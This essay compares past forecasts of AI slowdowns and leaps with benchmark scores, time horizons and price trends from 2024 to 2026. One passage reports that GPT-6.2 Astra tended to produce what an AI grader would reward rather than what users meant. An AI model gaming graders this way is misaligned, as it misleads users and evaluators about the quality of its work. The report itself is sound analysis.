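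Flat output is therefore weak evidence of flat capability. But anyone can blame a bottleneck for any disappointing result, so this explanation is more convincing when it leads to a testable prediction, such as that releases will rise once a firm speeds up its reviews.

An experiment can also remove the bottlenecks. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released about four months apart. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, with no reviewers or customers to wait for. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But a computer can grade this task by timing the script, so it is still the kind of work that RL suits best. A similar trial on work that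 people have to judge would better test whether newer models help as much there.

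## Forecasts of plateaus and leaps compared with what followed

Since 2024, journalists, researchers and company executives have predicted both an end to rapid AI progress and sudden leaps, and many of those predictions are now old enough to check. The predicted plateaus have not appeared, at least in the leading models' benchmark scores. A straight line extended through recent record scores would have predicted later scores better than any of the arguments for a slowdown, and would have stayed accurate for about a year.

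### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that leading developers were getting less than they had hoped from larger pre-training runs. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

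AI progress as a whole did not slow after the reports, although many readers took them to mean it would. When the reports appeared, the best score on the ECI was o1-mini's 136.6, and a year later it was Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. That is a rise of more than 16 points in 12 months, compared with about 10 in the 12 months before. Todd notes the irony that Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, when people were saying pre-training had hit a wall.

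The narrower claim about pre-training is harder to check because the reporters were describing unreleased models and private expectations. Public scores of non-reasoning models show no slowdown. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record for these models rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, faster than their long-run pace of 6 points a year. But developers were improving post-training at the same time, so these scores don't isolate the effect of pre-training. The gain per dollar could also have disappointed executives while the scores kept rising.

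### GPT-4.5 and pre-training without long reasoning

OpenAI released Orion, its largest model so far, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman had warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times its price for GPT-4o. Many early users liked the model's writing but thought the improvement was small for the price.

The ECI scores of the models around it show why people reacted this way:

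| Model | Release | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (updated version) | November 2024 | no | 129.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | yes | 139.7 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | yes | 141.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | no | 137.5 |

GPT-4.5 scored more than 8 points higher than GPT-4o and was the best non-reasoning model of its time, so more pre-training still helped. But it scored 5 points lower than o1, released ten weeks earlier, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. It also trailed o3-mini, a small and cheap model.

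DeepSeek-R1 is perhaps the most telling comparison. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 4.5 points less than GPT-4.5, yet R1 scored 2 points more. RL and long reasoning had taken a weaker base further than sheer size had taken a stronger one. (The intervals for R1 and GPT-4.5 do overlap, so the comparison with o1 is firmer.)

The scores show that by early 2025, pre-training without long reasoning was no longer enough to reach the frontier. Pre-training may still have been worth the money, because in the chess experiments described earlier, a better base model raised the whole RL curve. A fair test would apply the same RL to GPT-4.5's base and to a smaller one. GPT-4.5's advantage from size was brief, though, as GPT-4.1 matched it within seven weeks at a price of $2 per million input tokens.

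### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Expectations for GPT-5 were very high when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Altman compared it to having an expert with a doctorate in every subject. But the launch presentation included charts with bars of the wrong height. The router, which decides whether a question gets a quick answer or long reasoning, also broke on the first day and made the model seem much worse than it was. Users complained about losing GPT-4o until OpenAI brought it back. That month the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

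GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. It scored 150.0, and Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models gives 150.1 on its release date. This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150, so only its distance from other models is informative. GPT-5 is also one of the 13 models used to fit the line, so the line was bound to pass fairly close to it.

A stricter test uses only the five reasoning models that had set records before GPT-5, from o1-mini to o3-pro. A line through their scores rises by 14.4 points a year and predicts 150.5 for GPT-5's release date, half a point above its actual score. A forecaster in July 2025 could have drawn nearly the same line from the slightly different scores available then.

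So why did the model feel like a small step? Mostly because OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names:

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain | Gain as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 13 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 7.0 | 21 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.9 | 26 |
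| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 9 |

The score rose by almost 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but only 2.9 of those points came between o3 and GPT-5.

What people noticed also depended on which model they had been using. A subscriber who already had o3 gained 2.9 points, while someone coming from GPT-4o could gain about 20 if the router chose long reasoning. Epoch AI has no separate score for GPT-5's quick answers, but it rates the quick "Instant" version of GPT-5.5, released the following spring, 15 points below the reasoning version, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace.

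By August 2025, OpenAI's gains had shrunk for three releases in a row, as had its yearly rate of improvement, which fell from 26 points to 9. Sceptics could reasonably have extended that pattern to predict a plateau within months, though few did. Instead, OpenAI's main series gained about 11 points over the next 11 months. The overall record rose by 12.5 points in the ten months to June 2026, about the same pace as between o1-mini and GPT-5. Three releases were too few to distinguish a lasting slowdown from the end of an unusually fast start.

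### Record scores that feel like small steps

In November 2026, the reception of a new model again differed from its scores. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous ECI record by 5 points, but Mowshowitz wrote that for most purposes it would not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5. He recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. A much stronger model has little room to do better on everyday requests that an earlier model already handled well, just as on a nearly saturated benchmark.

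The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra were different. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that feedback was mostly negative because the model solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what its user wanted. Mowshowitz also found it good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user meant. Epoch AI's test on its own work is consistent with these complaints, since GPT-6.2 Astra's average score was no higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

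First impressions are therefore poor evidence of a plateau in measured capability, but they can reveal a lack of progress on things that benchmarks miss. In this case, the users' impressions and the ECI scores were probably both accurate.

### Time horizons in 2026

By early 2026, time horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months. One forecast at the time was that the doubling time would lengthen to seven months by the end of the year, on the grounds that the faster pace came from a one-off expansion of RL.

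METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, so the forecast seems to have been wrong. But the length of the tasks that models can now do is less decisive. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in late November 2025, these are the horizons that different assumptions imply a year later:

| Doubling time after November 2025 | Horizon in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
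| 7 months throughout | 16 hours |
| Rising steadily from 3.5 to 7 months during 2026 | 29 hours |
| 3.5 months throughout | 54 hours |

The actual figure, about 40 hours, is between the last two, and it is consistent with both because any single horizon could be wrong by a factor of two. A doubling time estimated from many releases also responds slowly to a recent change. These results are hard to reconcile with an immediate return to the old pace, but they don't rule out a mild slowdown late in the year.

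The forecast looks a little better at higher reliability. Todd noted in spring 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend on the headline measure, the length of tasks it could do half the time, but on the trend or slightly below it for tasks it could do 80% of the time. He put its horizon at 14 hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%.

Other forecasters underestimated progress from the start. In January 2026, Cotra, who knew the data as well as almost anyone, expected the horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that in February, and within weeks Cotra wrote that the forecast had been much too conservative.

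### Forecasts of a leap

Predictions of faster progress have a mixed record too. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The share rose, but much more slowly than he predicted. In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the heaviest corporate users of AI, put it at 80% for its own code.

Some researchers may have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, although Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

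Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low for Anthropic but may have been nearly right for the industry. METR's figure includes acceleration from causes other than AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which would make the speedup from AI alone about 1.6 times, still well above Greenblatt's range. But METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration too, the speedup from AI is about 1.3 times, the top of his range.

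In the spring, Todd proposed testing whether AI progress was accelerating by checking whether the next one or two big releases landed above the ECI trend. He doubted that there was a lasting acceleration, and he gave the test about three months. The results over those months supported his view. Claude Fable 5 came out half a point above Epoch AI's trend line in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each came out about 2 points below it in July. The test was a good one, but its result changed soon after the three months ended.

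The best-known forecast of a leap is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. Mowshowitz calculates that a twofold speedup puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario. That conclusion depends on METR's estimate, which is rather uncertain.

### The autumn models against Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI based its line on data up to 1 September 2026 and extended it to the end of the year, so the models released that autumn are a test of it. The scores below are the latest available, and the last two columns come from Epoch AI's weekly projections.

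| Model | Public release | ECI | Projection for that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 169 | about 166 | +3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 169 | about 166 | +3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 166 | 166.8 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | +6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | about 168 | about +6 |

Epoch AI projected a score of 168.3 for 19 November, with a 90% interval from 164.7 to 174.4. The record of 174 is just inside that interval. On the day Fable 5.2 came out, the interval's upper bound was 173.9, almost exactly the model's score.

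Fable 5.2's score, at the edge of the 90% interval, isn't extraordinary by itself, but it stands out against the earlier record-holders. The 13 models used to fit the trend line were all within 2.2 points of it, while Fable 5.2 was 6 points above, or about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point. GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly matched the score, which makes a fluke less likely, although the two models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and their scores could share the same errors.

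Lee first reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which was right on the projected line, but the revised score of 169 is 3 points above it. Some of the excess may come from comparing scores from Epoch AI's new method with an old projection, but the change of method was too small to account for 6 points. A 6-point gap is also well beyond the usual uncertainty between models, since Epoch AI puts the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, and their scores differ by only 3 points.

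Google's result fits the old trend better. According to Mantell and Stewart, Gemini 4 Argon came closer to the frontier than any Google model since February and scored 9 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September. Much of that gain reflects a change of model class, since Flash models are Google's cheaper ones. Artificial Analysis scores the later Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 on its own index, one point above Claude Opus 5.5, so Google may be nearer to the frontier than Argon's score suggests.

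Prices also fell faster than their trend. Artificial Analysis rates GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, roughly two months later. At the trend rate of a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, the cost would still have been around 70 to 75% of the original. This is one pair of models on one index, and costs tend to fall fastest just after a model sets a high score, so the yearly trend may well still hold.

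### Which methods worked, and for how long

The line through the five record-holders up to June 2025, which came within half a point of GPT-5, can also be extended to later records. It gives a good idea of how long a simple forecast lasts:

| Record-setting model | Months after June 2025 | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 150.5 | 150.0 | 0.5 too high |
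| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 154.6 | 153.1 | 1.5 too high |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 160.7 | 161.7 | 1.0 too low |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 162.6 | 162.5 | 0.1 too high |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17 | 168.6 | 174 | 5.4 too low |

The errors stayed within 1.5 points, or about six weeks of progress, for a year. The near-perfect result at 12 months is partly luck, since five models are too few to determine a slope that precisely. The exercise also involves some hindsight, because it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated later and starts with the first reasoning models, which was a sensible choice in June 2025 but not the only one.

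Expert forecasts did worse over a longer period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters (people with unusually good records on general questions) and specialists in subjects such as AI. When the institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

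That comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had to forecast three years ahead, over a period when reasoning models arrived. A trend line drawn in 2022 would also have missed that change. The specialists still gave the actual outcomes more than twice the probability that the generalists did.

Arguments about causes have a more mixed record. The insiders of 2024 were probably right that pre-training was yielding smaller gains than they had hoped, and the forecast of early 2026 was right that RL could grow from a tiny share of compute only once. Both wrongly assumed that developers would find nothing to replace what was running short. Such arguments can show where a trend is vulnerable, but they have been a poor guide to when it will break. The two clearest breaks so far, in 2024 and perhaps in late 2026, were both upwards.
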